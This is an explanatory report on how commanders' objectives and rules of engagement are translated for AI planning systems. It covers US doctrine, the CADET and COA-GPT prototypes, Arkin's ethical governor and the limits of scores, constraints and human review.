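# Delegating military objectives and rules of engagement to AI planning systems

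## How commanders' aims and rules of engagement become plans

Military planning turns what a commander wants to achieve into instructions that units, ships and aircraft can carry out. Staff officers have traditionally done this by hand. They study the situation, draft several possible plans, check them against the law and standing orders on the use of force, and write up the one the commander picks. Armed forces now use software for parts of this work, including sorting intelligence, proposing targets, estimating damage, and drafting or ranking whole plans. Translating commanders' aims and rules for software is difficult because they are written in ordinary language, for people who share the commanders' training and can ask questions, whereas software works from quantities and conditions that somebody has to specify beforehand. Most of the vocabulary below is American, because much US doctrine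 is public.

### Objectives and intent

An objective is the result that a military operation is meant to achieve. Lawyers use "military objective" to mean a thing that forces may lawfully attack, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes the two terms in a footnote. For example, an operation's objective might be to leave the enemy's guns without shells, while an ammunition depot is a military objective in the legal sense.

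Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state (the conditions that should hold when it is over), written to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), explains that the statement is kept short because no plan can cover every possibility, no one person knows enough to make every important decision, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more than headquarters does. The manual traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke thought that no plan reached with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to name the principal objective and the specific missions and leave tactical detail to subordinates. A maxim quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* states this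 as a rule for writing orders: "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be."

Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross the river before Friday. On Wednesday, enemy engineers start laying a pontoon bridge five kilometres upstream. A captain who considers only the assigned task will keep the whole company at the bridge, while one who considers the order's purpose will send part of it upstream. A more detailed order would have given the captain more instructions to follow wrongly or disobey.

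This works only among people who understand one another, and the U.S. Army wants subordinates to know the intent of both their own commander and the commander two levels up. Commanders who delegate authority under this doctrine remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when, where, against whom and how forces may use force. They draw on law, policy and operational need, and the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, gives examples of each. For policy reasons, a government may put lawful targets off limits to influence world opinion or limit escalation. For operational reasons, a commander may allow a unit on exercise abroad to fire only in self-defence, so that everyone treats the deployment as training. A plan can be lawful and still break the ROE, because ROE may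 never exceed the legal limits and quite often tighten them, as the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) notes in the foreword to its ROE handbook.

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves a standing set of rules of engagement, most of which is secret. The 2005 version was still current when the *Operational Law Handbook* appeared. The Secretary can add rules for a theatre or a mission, and lower commanders can add their own. They must notify the Secretary if they tighten rules the Secretary approved.

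The amendments are known as supplemental measures. Those reserved to the President, the Secretary or a combatant commander (the head of a major US command, often one covering a whole region) generally permit a weapon or tactic that is otherwise restricted. Those left to subordinate commanders only impose restrictions, and until someone issues one, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic and reasonable force. This is awkward because the absence of a measure can mean either that a weapon or tactic is allowed or that it isn't, depending on which level of command the measure is left to.

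The rules are also spread across many documents. The U.S. Air Force lists standing, theatre and operation-specific ROE, along with other documents that have similar force: daily special instructions, short amending orders, no-strike lists and folders on individual targets. A target folder may bar certain weapons at the end of a site nearest a school, for example. In Afghanistan, NATO and US rules applied in the same area at the same time, and a crew's mission determined which set it had to follow. Keeping track of the current rules takes work, and they can change fast in the first days of an operation.

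Limits on force for the mission do not affect a commander's right and obligation to defend the unit, so a commander may still defend a crew when force is restricted for diplomatic reasons. The right arises from a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force, or from demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Whoever is present judges imminence from all the facts known at the time, and under the US rules "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". "Hostile intent" is an open-textured term, meaning that applying it takes judgment in each case. However, unit commanders may limit individual self-defence by their own members, and the *Operational Law Handbook* acknowledges that the line between defending a unit and pursuing its mission is not always clear.

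There is one large exception to judging people by what they do. Once a competent authority declares a force hostile, US units may attack its members for belonging to it, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The decision to attack then depends on identifying someone as a member of that force.

### Distinction, proportionality, precautions

Three principles of the law of armed conflict recur wherever software helps to choose targets.

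The principle of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A building's status depends on its current use, so a house becomes a lawful target if the enemy runs a command post from it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty the United States has not joined, also requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian object is civilian when they are in doubt.

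Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. The U.S. Air Force uses the example of an armoured vehicle parked at a school. The vehicle is a military objective, but the commander must still weigh the likely harm around it, and this should affect the choice of weapon.

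The rule of precautions in attack requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to refrain if the harm would be excessive. Proportionality assessments depend on that verification. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) points out that an officer who wrongly believes a building to be an unoccupied military facility will forecast little civilian harm, and the forecast will appear sound.

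### The targeting cycle

Targeting means selecting and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The US targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides this work into six phases, which may overlap and repeat. Staffs use the same phases for targets planned in advance and for those that appear at short notice, but go through them faster for the latter.

1. **Commander's objectives, guidance and intent.** The commander sets out the end state, the objectives, the priorities among targets and who may approve what. Staff also choose measures that will show whether the objectives are coming closer. Software has the smallest part here.

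2. **Target development and prioritisation.** Analysts study a system, such as the enemy's fuel supply, for the parts whose loss would matter, and open an electronic folder on each candidate. Target vetting is a check by intelligence agencies that the intelligence behind a candidate is accurate. Validation is a separate check that the candidate serves the objectives and complies with the law and the ROE. Validation is a standard step. Vetting is optional under the 2018 manual, on the ground that vetting everything would swamp the agencies and starve the riskiest cases of attention. Survivors go on a ranked list for the commander's approval. Machine learning (software that derives its behaviour from data) has made its most visible entry here. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe models that recognise vehicles, aircraft and soldiers in sensor feeds, and others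 that fuse many feeds or nominate targets. Just Security places the likely failure behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in this phase.

3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists match weapons to targets and forecast the results. Their work includes a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm made before a strike. Software is long established in this phase: the U.S. Air Force names a standard program for weapon effects and another, mandatory across the services, for collateral damage from bombs and missiles. *JP 3-60* rules out letting a numeric process, or casualty estimates alone, settle whether a strike goes ahead.

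4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** Planners pair forces with targets, the commander approves, amends or rejects the list, and tasking orders go out. Decision-support software can generate and rank courses of action. A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for reaching an objective, offered to a commander for choice.

5. **Mission planning and force execution.** Units plan in detail and act. They are also supposed to confirm the target's identity and check that hitting it still serves the objective. Software enters through mission-planning aids and, in some weapons, through guidance that takes over when the link to the operator fails.

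6. **Combat assessment.** Staff compare the results with the objectives and feed the answer into the next round. They need fresh imagery for this, as they do for finding targets, and much the same image-analysis tools can serve both.

Each phase uses material from the earlier ones. In layered automation, one automated step takes another's output as its input, so a mistake in a target folder can pass through several programs even when all of them are working correctly.

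### What a planning system works from

A planning system is software that produces or ranks courses of action, target lists or assignments of forces. In its plainest form it has four parts: a model *m* of the situation, a set *A* of possible actions, a score *S*, and constraints *C*. The score is the number the system tries to raise, standing in for the objective. A constraint is a condition a plan must meet whatever its score. The computation is then

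maximise *S*(*a*, *m*) over all plans *a* in *A* for which every condition in *C* holds.

In language models that draft plans from a written request, training and the wording of the request serve the same purposes as such a formula, but less visibly, because the models contain no formula that people can read.

Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, expects that armed forces will not give machines orders in the traditional sense at all. People will instruct them through the way they build the system, through programmed parameters for objectives and constraints, and through operators' input during the mission. Set beside an order written for people, the four parts look like this:

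| Part of the planning system | Nearest thing in an order | What is hard to carry across |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the situation | Account of the enemy, the ground and one's own forces | A subordinate can look up and see that the account is wrong; a model stays wrong until new data correct it |
| Possible actions | Assigned tasks, with freedom over the means | Whatever the designers left out of the set |
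| Score | Objective and intent | A purpose in words has to become a number |
| Constraints | ROE, law, no-strike lists | Words such as "excessive", "feasible" and "hostile intent" |

The score used to rank plans is the first source of trouble. Suppose the objective is to stop supplies from reaching a coastal garrison, and the designers score plans by trucks destroyed. One plan destroys forty trucks and leaves the ferry running. Another destroys three trucks and closes both the ferry and the only road bridge. The system ranks the first plan higher, although supplies would still reach the garrison. Human staffs make this mistake too. The U.S. Air Force calls targeting that is no longer tied to objectives "target servicing" and treats it as a fault. But an officer who has read the commander's intent has grounds to object to such a plan, while the software's only objective is the number of trucks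 destroyed.

Some constraints, such as a geographical zone, a list of permitted tasks or a ban on engaging certain targets, are easy to turn into conditions a program can test. Vestner suggests ROE of roughly this kind for AI systems. Proportionality is harder to convert. If designers include civilian harm in a plan's score as a penalty, a large enough military gain will always outweigh it at the rate they fixed. If they set a ceiling on civilian harm instead, deaths below the ceiling do not affect the score. The legal rule requires a fresh weighing each time, which neither method provides. Researchers have nonetheless tried to write ROE as formal constraints, with partial success.

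### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

How much this matters depends on how the system's output is used. A system may advise, so that nothing happens until a person chooses. It may act under supervision, going ahead unless a person stops it. Or it may act alone, with nobody in a position to intervene. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as Vestner summarises it, distinguished similarly between semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons, but most planning systems only advise.

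Vestner argues that staff who receive machine recommendations quickly and in bulk may have no time to question them, or no way to retrace how the system reached them, and that the system then in effect issues orders. This was a forecast, not a finding, but it is plausible because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Labelling a system "advisory" is therefore little guide to its role in practice. The same software could provide advice at a headquarters that has an hour to review each recommendation and in effect issue orders at one that has twenty seconds.

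### Second-order effects

A second-order effect is a consequence of how people, machines or opponents adapt to a system, beyond the system's direct output. Military usage is broader, and *JP 3-60* counts collateral damage as a second-order effect of a strike. Navigation apps illustrate the narrower sense. An app's direct output is a route, such as a quicker way through a village to avoid a traffic jam. When thousands of drivers take that route, the village jams too and the council puts in speed bumps. The route becomes slow, even though the app worked correctly throughout.

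## Turning a commander's concept into a detailed plan: CADET and COA-GPT

Since at least the 1990s, the US Army has funded software that writes detailed battle plans. Two of its research prototypes, built a generation apart, turned a commander's rough concept into tasks for every unit. CADET, the older one, used rules that its developers wrote by hand with help from military officers, while COA-GPT, from 2024, used a commercial language model. Both were much faster than a human staff, but neither could dependably represent what a plan was for. The way they worked shows most clearly how an objective differs from the number used in its place.

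### CADET: from sketch to schedule

CADET (Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool) automated the stage of staff work in which three or four officers spend two to eight hours working out what every unit would have to do to carry out a commander's course of action. The commander has already drawn the course of action on a map and written a short statement to go with it. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd et al., 2016) gives a sample line from such a statement, in which a task force attacks along "axis Bull" to complete the destruction of an enemy battalion. For a division, the staff has to turn a handful of these lines into coordinated actions for 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a large table with time periods across the top and functions such as intelligence, manoeuvre and supply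 down the side.

CADET took the same sketch and statement in digital form. A typical input had 5 to 50 units, a map of boundaries and passable routes, 2 to 20 high-level tasks, and some conditions on their timing. The program then worked in rounds:

1. **Choose a task.** The program picked the task with the tightest timing or the highest priority.
2. **Break it down.** A hand-written rule for that type of task split it into smaller ones. If a unit had to lay a minefield, for example, the rule checked whether it was in range and had enough mines, and added a move or a resupply if not.
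3. **Find a route.** A standard shortest-path algorithm searched the road and terrain network, favouring speed or cover as required.
4. **Add the enemy's reaction.** Further rules supplied a likely enemy response and a friendly answer to it.
5. **Adjust the times.** If one task had to start between 30 minutes and two hours before another, narrowing the window for either one narrowed it for the other.
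6. **Assign units and estimate costs.** The program booked a unit for the task and forecast its losses, fuel and ammunition.

Each round added some 10 to 20 tasks, about a twentieth of the finished plan. The developers interleaved the steps because each depends on the others. For example, a detour to avoid an enemy unit delays a company's arrival, and a company that reaches a crossroads ten minutes after the enemy has a different job from one that gets there ten minutes before. The two jobs use different amounts of ammunition, which affects what the company can do next. Kott and colleagues found that very large and very small rounds both produced worse plans.

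CADET worked out the enemy's reactions using action-reaction-counteraction, a drill that Army staffs already used by hand. For example, when one brigade has to pass through another's positions to reach the enemy, both are exposed to artillery, so CADET looked for enemy guns in range, assumed that they would fire, and added tasks for finding and silencing them. It stopped after these three moves because anything further was too speculative to be useful. The program did not search through alternatives as a chess program does. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a rule could therefore give the enemy a reaction that would be foolish in the circumstances, making a large part of the plan wrong.

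CADET estimated casualties with a formula adapted from the work of the military historian T. N. Dupuy. The attacker's losses grow with the ratio of defending to attacking strength, raised to the power 0.41, so doubling the defenders adds about a third to the attacker's expected losses. Users found the results of Dupuy's own version implausible. Ground, Kott and Budd describe in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* how the team changed the equations and coefficients to match the judgement of panels of officers. This made the forecasts acceptable to users, but it also meant that CADET could not correct a mistake that most officers shared.

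If a plan had a problem, such as a unit that would run out of ammunition, CADET finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem. The developers had noticed that officers often knew a way around such problems or were willing to accept the risk to achieve the objective. This approach is sensible for fuel and timing, but it would be a bad way to handle rules of engagement, which a staff officer reviewing the plan usually has no authority to waive.

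A full run took about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop and produced up to 500 actions.

### The experiment against human staffs

Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from Army exercises for which the original sketches and handwritten matrices still existed, and ran CADET on the sketches. A retired officer then reviewed each result for about twenty minutes, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3% of the entries. To hide where the plans came from, the researchers prepared each one in two styles, which made twenty packages. They tidied copies of the human matrices to look like computer output, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to copies of the CADET matrices. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers between major and colonel, each graded four packages on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant the typical quality of current practice.

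CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human staffs' plans 4.4. CADET won two of the scenarios, lost two and drew one. Among the plans left in their original style, CADET's averaged 4.4 and the staffs' 3.9. CADET took about 0.4 person-hours per plan, compared with about 16 for the staffs. However, the 16 is an estimate from people who had taken part in or watched similar exercises, and the 0.4 excludes the time needed to enter the sketch.

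The grades show only that CADET's plans were not obviously worse than the human ones. Nine judges each graded four packages, which gives 36 reviews, or about 18 for each side, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2. With so few reviews and so much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a full point in either direction.

The judges graded the quality of a plan by whether it was correct and feasible, whether it was complete, and how it compared with the work they usually saw. The evaluation included no simulated battle and gave no role to the commanders whose concepts the plans were supposed to carry out. It therefore tested whether CADET could fill in a commander's sketch as competently as a staff, but not whether the resulting plan served the commander's purpose. That depended largely on the sketch itself, because CADET was supposed to work out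 the details of a strategy rather than invent one.

A second trial, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, came closer to real staff work. It used CADET inside a larger set of tools. *Incorporating AI into military decision making* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2003) describes how officers could enter courses of action into these tools by sketching and by using a restricted form of English. One team of eight officers planned by hand, and another eight used the tools. The team with the tools finished much faster with plans of comparable quality, and the observers saw no sign that the software pushed officers into planning by the book. With only one team on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the people. The US Air Force has since run its own trials with serving staffs.

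### Writing intent in a formal language

CADET represented intent in a narrow sense. In an early version, a unit could break off an attack once it had weakened the enemy to a set level, which the developers called the bypass criterion. Ground and colleagues explain that this didn't account for the purpose of a small supporting attack, which is to help the main attack succeed elsewhere. Such an attack often can't defeat the enemy in front of it, and isn't meant to. The team therefore attached an intent to each task. An attack could be intended to wear the enemy down without removing it completely, and artillery fire could be intended to suppress, mask, defeat or destroy. Changing the intent assigned to an attack changed how long it lasted and how many losses the program forecast.

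The developers also had to define the word "start". If a commander wants two attacks to start together, that could mean that both units set off at the same time or that they open fire at the same time. Users usually meant the moment of contact, so the developers gave each type of task an "anchor point". For one kind of attack, it was the first shot at the target, and for seizing an area, it was the first movement inside that area.

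These labels improved the arithmetic, but a label such as "attrit" describes only what a unit should do to the enemy, not why.

Other researchers tried to put whole orders, including their purpose, into a formal language. Their project, Battle Management Language, was a planned standard for exchanging orders and reports between command systems and simulations. Hieb and Schade (2007) observed that there was no well-established method of modelling a commander's intent. They wanted orders that software could process unambiguously but that still conveyed the commander's goals and concept of operations. These aims are in tension because a statement of intent is deliberately open-ended.

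*Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) starts from the usual military formula of who does what, where, when and why, and describes the many other things a machine would need. "Where" might mean the location of the unit or of the action. An order to march from A to B while avoiding C combines something to achieve with something to avoid. A person understands this easily, but software needs the prohibition as a separate "negative task". Conditions such as "supplies are sufficient for the attack" are harder still, because the fuel required depends on the terrain, the weather and the kind of operation, and the ammunition depends on the enemy and on how well trained the troops are.

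Tolk and colleagues' most important point is that systems have to share the formula for measuring success as well as the term for it. Two systems may both have a definition of a successful breakthrough, but one may count the forces left in the objective area while the other compares the two sides' remaining strength. Tolk and colleagues wanted soldiers to define these measures in a form that both soldiers and machines could understand.

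*Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Heib and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to cover effects and "expressives", the linguists' term for utterances that convey a speaker's attitude. A later project by IBM and Britain's defence research laboratory used Controlled English, a subset of English with a strict grammar that people can read and software can parse. Klapiscak, Ibbotson and colleagues, in *An Interoperable Framework for Distributed Coalition Planning*, wanted to record the reasons for a plan as well, because the document that one headquarters hands to the next usually omits the assumptions and rejected options behind it. In one of their examples, engineers can't start building a bridge before hour 18 because they have to clear a road until then. The system represents this dependency, so software can recalculate the start time if the road takes longer.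 In another, troops need protection while crossing a bridge because the enemy is on the far side. The system records that reason only as quoted plain text, which it can display but not reason with.

A formal language can thus record a purpose in a labelled field. But none of these proposals included a way to work out how a purpose applies in an unforeseen situation, or which of two conflicting purposes should take priority.

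People are not very good at this either. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes an exercise with four US Army battalions. The battalion commanders wrote orders, including statements of intent, and four company commanders in each battalion planned from them. Shattuck then presented two surprises. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aims. In the other, it had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that their subordinates' decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. Three of those matches were coincidences, and in three others the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander would have done, so a strict count gives 11. In some cases the two officers disagreed on what "delay" meant.

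Software should therefore not be held to a standard of perfect understanding that officers don't meet. But the company commanders who went wrong had generally not consulted the statement of intent, which more training can fix, whereas a program can't consult the purpose if it has no representation of it.

### COA-GPT: doctrine and mission in a prompt

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the Army Research Laboratory dropped both the formal grammar and the hand-written rules, and gave the mission in plain language to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the task setup and scoring method still matter.

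The researchers instructed the model to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. A few sentences of doctrine followed, listing forms of manoeuvre, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the basic kinds of offensive and defensive task. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and finally seize an objective called Lion East. The researchers also supplied the coordinates of four bridges, a list of all units with their positions and, in some runs, a map image. A user could change the terrain or the forces by editing the text, without retraining the model.

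Within seconds the model returned one or more plans, each with a name, a short overview and a command for every unit. Under the instructions, the overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, why its losses and use of resources were acceptable, and how it would accomplish the mission. The simulator executed only the commands, so an overview could describe a cautious advance while the commands sent every unit over the same bridge, and only a person who read both would notice.

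Users could ask for changes in ordinary English. In the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich scripted two requests and applied them to every plan that received feedback. The first was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second was to assign only the scout unit to one particular bridge and split the remaining ground forces into two groups that would advance on the enemy's artillery. The model revised the plans accordingly. Goecks and Waytowich present this as following the commander's intent, but it is better evidence of following instructions, since the second request even specified which of the two available commands to use. A test of intent would have given the model a purpose, such as keeping enemy aircraft away from the crossings, and let it choose the tasks.

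The battle took place in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units that defended fixed positions or patrolled a fixed route. The score was

*S* = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed − retreats over a bridge − own units lost).

Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. They note that the game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs per version provide little more evidence than five separate observations.

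Without any feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that had learned the scenario by trial and error, one of them across 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, the best version scored within 3.4% of a human expert. These scores don't show that COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the earlier systems, with or without feedback, while destroying about as many of the enemy's. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were high because it gave each unit one command at the start, whereas the human and the other systems could adjust throughout the battle.

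That is plausible, but the formula also helps explain how a plan with higher losses could still score higher. If COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemy units and lost more of its own, its higher score must have come mostly from more crossings or fewer retreats. A unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed adds 10 points and subtracts 10, for a net of zero. The mission was to seize Lion East, but the score as Goecks and Waytowich describe it has no term for Lion East, so a force could score very well without taking it.

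### A longer chain

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) proposes using a language model as the first step in a longer planning process covering land, sea, air, cyber and electromagnetic operations. Park, Shim and Kim work at South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the state defence research agency. In their design, the language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the intent of the two commanders above, the assigned tasks and the tasks these imply. Other models turn images, speech and sensor data into a map of the enemy. If observers have not found a unit expected from enemy doctrine, a generative model estimates its position, which the map shows with a dashed line. Further software produces candidate plans, tests them in a wargame against the enemy's most likely plan, and recommends one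 on criteria such as probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The commander receives an explanation and keeps the final decision.

Park and colleagues report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how well this would work. The design is still a clear example of layered automation. The wargame takes an estimated enemy position and produces a probability of success, which no longer shows the dashed line marking that position as an estimate. The first step outputs the commander's intent, but Park and colleagues do not name it among the criteria for the last step, and someone still has to decide what counts as success in the wargame.

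### The price of a bridge

An invented example shows how much can depend on that decision. A commander orders a brigade to delay the enemy's advance and to keep a bridge usable, because a counter-attack will need it the following week. The planning system gives a plan 10 points for every enemy unit delayed and subtracts 5 for every friendly unit lost. It compares two plans:

| Plan | Enemy units delayed | Own units lost | Bridge afterwards | Score |
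|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the bridge | 6 | 1 | Gone | 60 − 5 = 55 |
| Defend the bridge | 5 | 3 | Usable | 50 − 15 = 35 |

The system recommends destroying the bridge, which scores 20 points higher even though it defeats half of the commander's intent. The calculation is correct, and changing the two weights doesn't help. Destroying the bridge delays more enemy units and loses fewer friendly ones, so it scores higher with any positive weights.

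The designers have to include the bridge in the score. If a usable bridge is worth *v* points, defending it scores 35 + *v*, which is more than 55 only if *v* is more than 20. At the system's rates, 20 points is the value of delaying two more enemy units or saving four friendly ones. No order includes such a figure, and the commander has probably never thought of one.

The threshold also changes with the situation. If the defenders have only an even chance of saving the bridge, the plan gains *v*/2 on average, so defending the bridge takes priority only if it is worth more than 40 points.

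The designers could instead make the bridge a constraint and reject every plan that destroys it. The system would then recommend defending the bridge regardless of losses. If defending meant losing 15 units, its score would be 50 − 75 = −25 and the system would still recommend it, although many commanders would by then prefer to blow up the bridge. A term in the score fixes in advance how many extra losses are acceptable to save the bridge, while a constraint sets no limit. The commander wants a limit that changes with how the battle is going. Designers who encode limits on civilian harm face the same choice.

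### What a commander would have to notice

Commanders don't have to accept the first draft, and both prototypes were designed for people to revise the plans. CADET's users could change the sketch or edit the table, and COA-GPT's average scores rose and became less variable after feedback. Human review seems sufficient in the bridge example, because an officer who has read the order and sees two plans on one page, the first called "destroy the bridge", will object.

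It is less convincing for a plan of realistic size. CADET's reviewer took about twenty minutes per plan, which would leave 2.4 seconds for each action in a plan with 500 actions. The demolition would be one entry among the engineers' tasks. A worse plan might include no demolition but send so much heavy traffic over the bridge that it is unusable by the following week. To notice this, the reviewer would have to add up many entries that are individually harmless.

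CADET's users also had trouble reading its matrices, although they knew the format. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table may work well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but badly as a presentation of someone else's. The program let users go through a plan a few tasks at a time and intervene along the way, but most did this only a few times before they trusted the results and had the software produce the whole plan at once. That may have been reasonable given how well the plans scored, but automation bias would begin the same way.

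A reviewer cannot detect some faults from the draft plan alone. If the system generates twenty plans and shows the commander the three with the highest scores, but the score ignores the bridge, all three may destroy it. The commander would not know that the plan ranked ninth had found a way to defend it. The reviewer may also be an officer at a lower headquarters who has the list of tasks but not the reasons for them, a gap that Klapiscak and colleagues tried to close.

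Neither prototype's main experiment tested whether people catch such faults. The light editing of CADET's plans could mean that the plans were good or that the reviewer missed faults, and the researchers planted no errors to determine which. In the COA-GPT experiment, a script supplied the corrections, so nobody had to find faults.

A fault that an officer catches can come back. Kott and colleagues expected officers to use CADET rather like a spreadsheet, changing an input and recalculating within seconds. Deleting the demolition from one draft corrects only that draft. If the score still gives the bridge no value, the next recalculation can add the demolition again, and the officer has to catch it every time.

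It would probably help to show the commander the threshold as well as the ranking. Here, defending comes first only if keeping the bridge matters more than delaying two more enemy units. Most commanders could make that judgment without giving the bridge a numerical value, and it would partly meet Tolk and colleagues' call for a measure of success that soldiers define and can read. But the software can show thresholds only for consequences it tracks, so whoever built the model must have thought to include the bridge.

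## Writing rules of engagement as formal constraints: the ethical governor and its successors

A rule that no plan may break looks easier to program than a commander's purpose, because the software only has to check whether a plan complies. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known early attempt to program rules of engagement this way. According to Communications of the ACM, he proposed the project to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years for a survey of opinion, a design and a prototype. He published the design in 2007, and by 2009 his team was running a prototype, the "ethical governor", in simulation.

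The ethical governor worked well for rules about places and lists, but poorly for terms such as "excessive". Later designs have mostly left the interpretation of such terms to a lawyer or to an officer contacted by radio, or replaced the terms with a number that someone has to supply.

### The test an action had to pass

The governor sat between the software that chose a robot's actions and the machinery that carried them out. Arkin named it after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within bounds. The governor checked any use of lethal force before the robot carried it out. If the action failed the check, the governor replaced it with a harmless one, prompted the planning software to try again and showed the operator which rule was involved.

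Arkin's team wrote each rule as a record containing its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin (the laws of war or the ROE), whether it was switched on, a description in words for the operator, and a logical formula. The laws of war went into a long-term store that nobody could change without two-key permission, and the ROE for a particular mission went into a short-term store.

The governor allowed a lethal action *a* in a situation *s* only if it met four conditions:

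1. **Identification.** The sensors' certainty about the target, λ, reached a threshold τ that staff had set before the mission.
2. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition was false for *a* in *s*.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation was true for *a* in *s*.
4. **Civilian harm.** The software could find a weapon and a release point that kept the expected harm within the limit for that target.

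Somebody also had to have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it before the check began.

The robot could attack only if no prohibition applied and an obligation required the attack. This is cautious, but it leaves out permissions, and ROE usually grant authority by saying what a soldier "may" do. To let the robot attack convoys, a programmer had to write that it must attack them, and in one demonstration the team used the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged". This encoding removes the choice that a soldier with permission to fire has to hold fire.

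The team tested the governor on a simulated drone flying a fixed route through two zones where it had permission to attack. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it recognised, so that only the governor could stop it. In the first scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor had a prohibition protecting cultural property, whose formula was true if the drone had identified a target near a cultural landmark. The cemetery counted as a landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

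The formula was based on a law that forbids attacks on cultural property, but it forbade attacks on anything close to such property, so somebody had to set the distance. It also made no exception for a landmark that the enemy was using as a firing position, although legal protection depends on how a site is used. The programmers erred towards restraint here, but they were still setting rules that the law doesn't contain.

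### Expected civilian harm

For the fourth condition, the team gave each target a military necessity from 1 to 5 and looked up how much harm to accept:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Within the limit on civilian harm, the software searched for the release point that would do the least harm. Arkin took this from the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which attackers must actively try to reduce harm to civilians, even if that requires some sacrifice. This search improves on a limit alone. But the published algorithm tried the most effective weapon first and stopped at the first one that passed, so it never considered a less effective weapon that might have achieved the objective with fewer casualties.

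In the second scenario, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The target had a necessity of 2. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, although anyone in the taxi might die.

The bottom row of the table is worrying because at level 5 it permits even the highest category of harm, whereas the legal ban on excessive harm applies to every target, however important. The team described the values as purely hypothetical, and a stricter table would be easy to write, but it would still depend on a number that somebody had assigned to a type of target in advance. One convoy may be carrying field kitchens and another may be carrying shells to guns that are firing on a town. A commander would weigh the two differently, but the table has only one entry, "small convoy", for both.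 The problem is not confined to prototypes, since Israeli forces reportedly used numerical casualty limits in Gaza.

The whole design also depended on the first condition. The team assumed that sensors would one day distinguish combatants from civilians and accurately estimate how certain each identification was. Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the summary of the 117-page design report, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

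### Encoding a six-line card

Soldiers rarely work from the full ROE. As Vestner notes, they often carry a memory card with a simplified version. Suppose that a force is guarding a river crossing with soldiers and armed uncrewed vehicles, and that its card has six lines. A programmer might encode them like this:

| Line on the card | Condition the software tests | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use force only inside the marked area | The target's coordinates lie inside a polygon | Yes |
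| 2. Do not attack sites on the no-strike list | The predicted damage area touches no listed site | Yes, if the list is right |
| 3. Do not fire across the river | The line of fire does not cross the river | Yes, until line 6 applies |
| 4. You may use force against anyone showing hostile intent | The person is armed, approaching, within 100 metres and ignoring a warning | No |
| 5. Do not attack if harm to civilians would be excessive | Expected harm is below the limit for this type of target | No |
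| 6. Nothing here limits your right to defend your unit | None that fits with line 3 | No |

The boundary works as a formal constraint because every point on a map is either inside it or outside it. The programmer must decide whether the rule applies to the vehicle, the target or the area of damage, and add a margin for errors in position. After that, any two competent programmers would get the same answers. The no-strike list works nearly as well, but the software checks only the list, so it can't protect a clinic that opened last week and hasn't been added.

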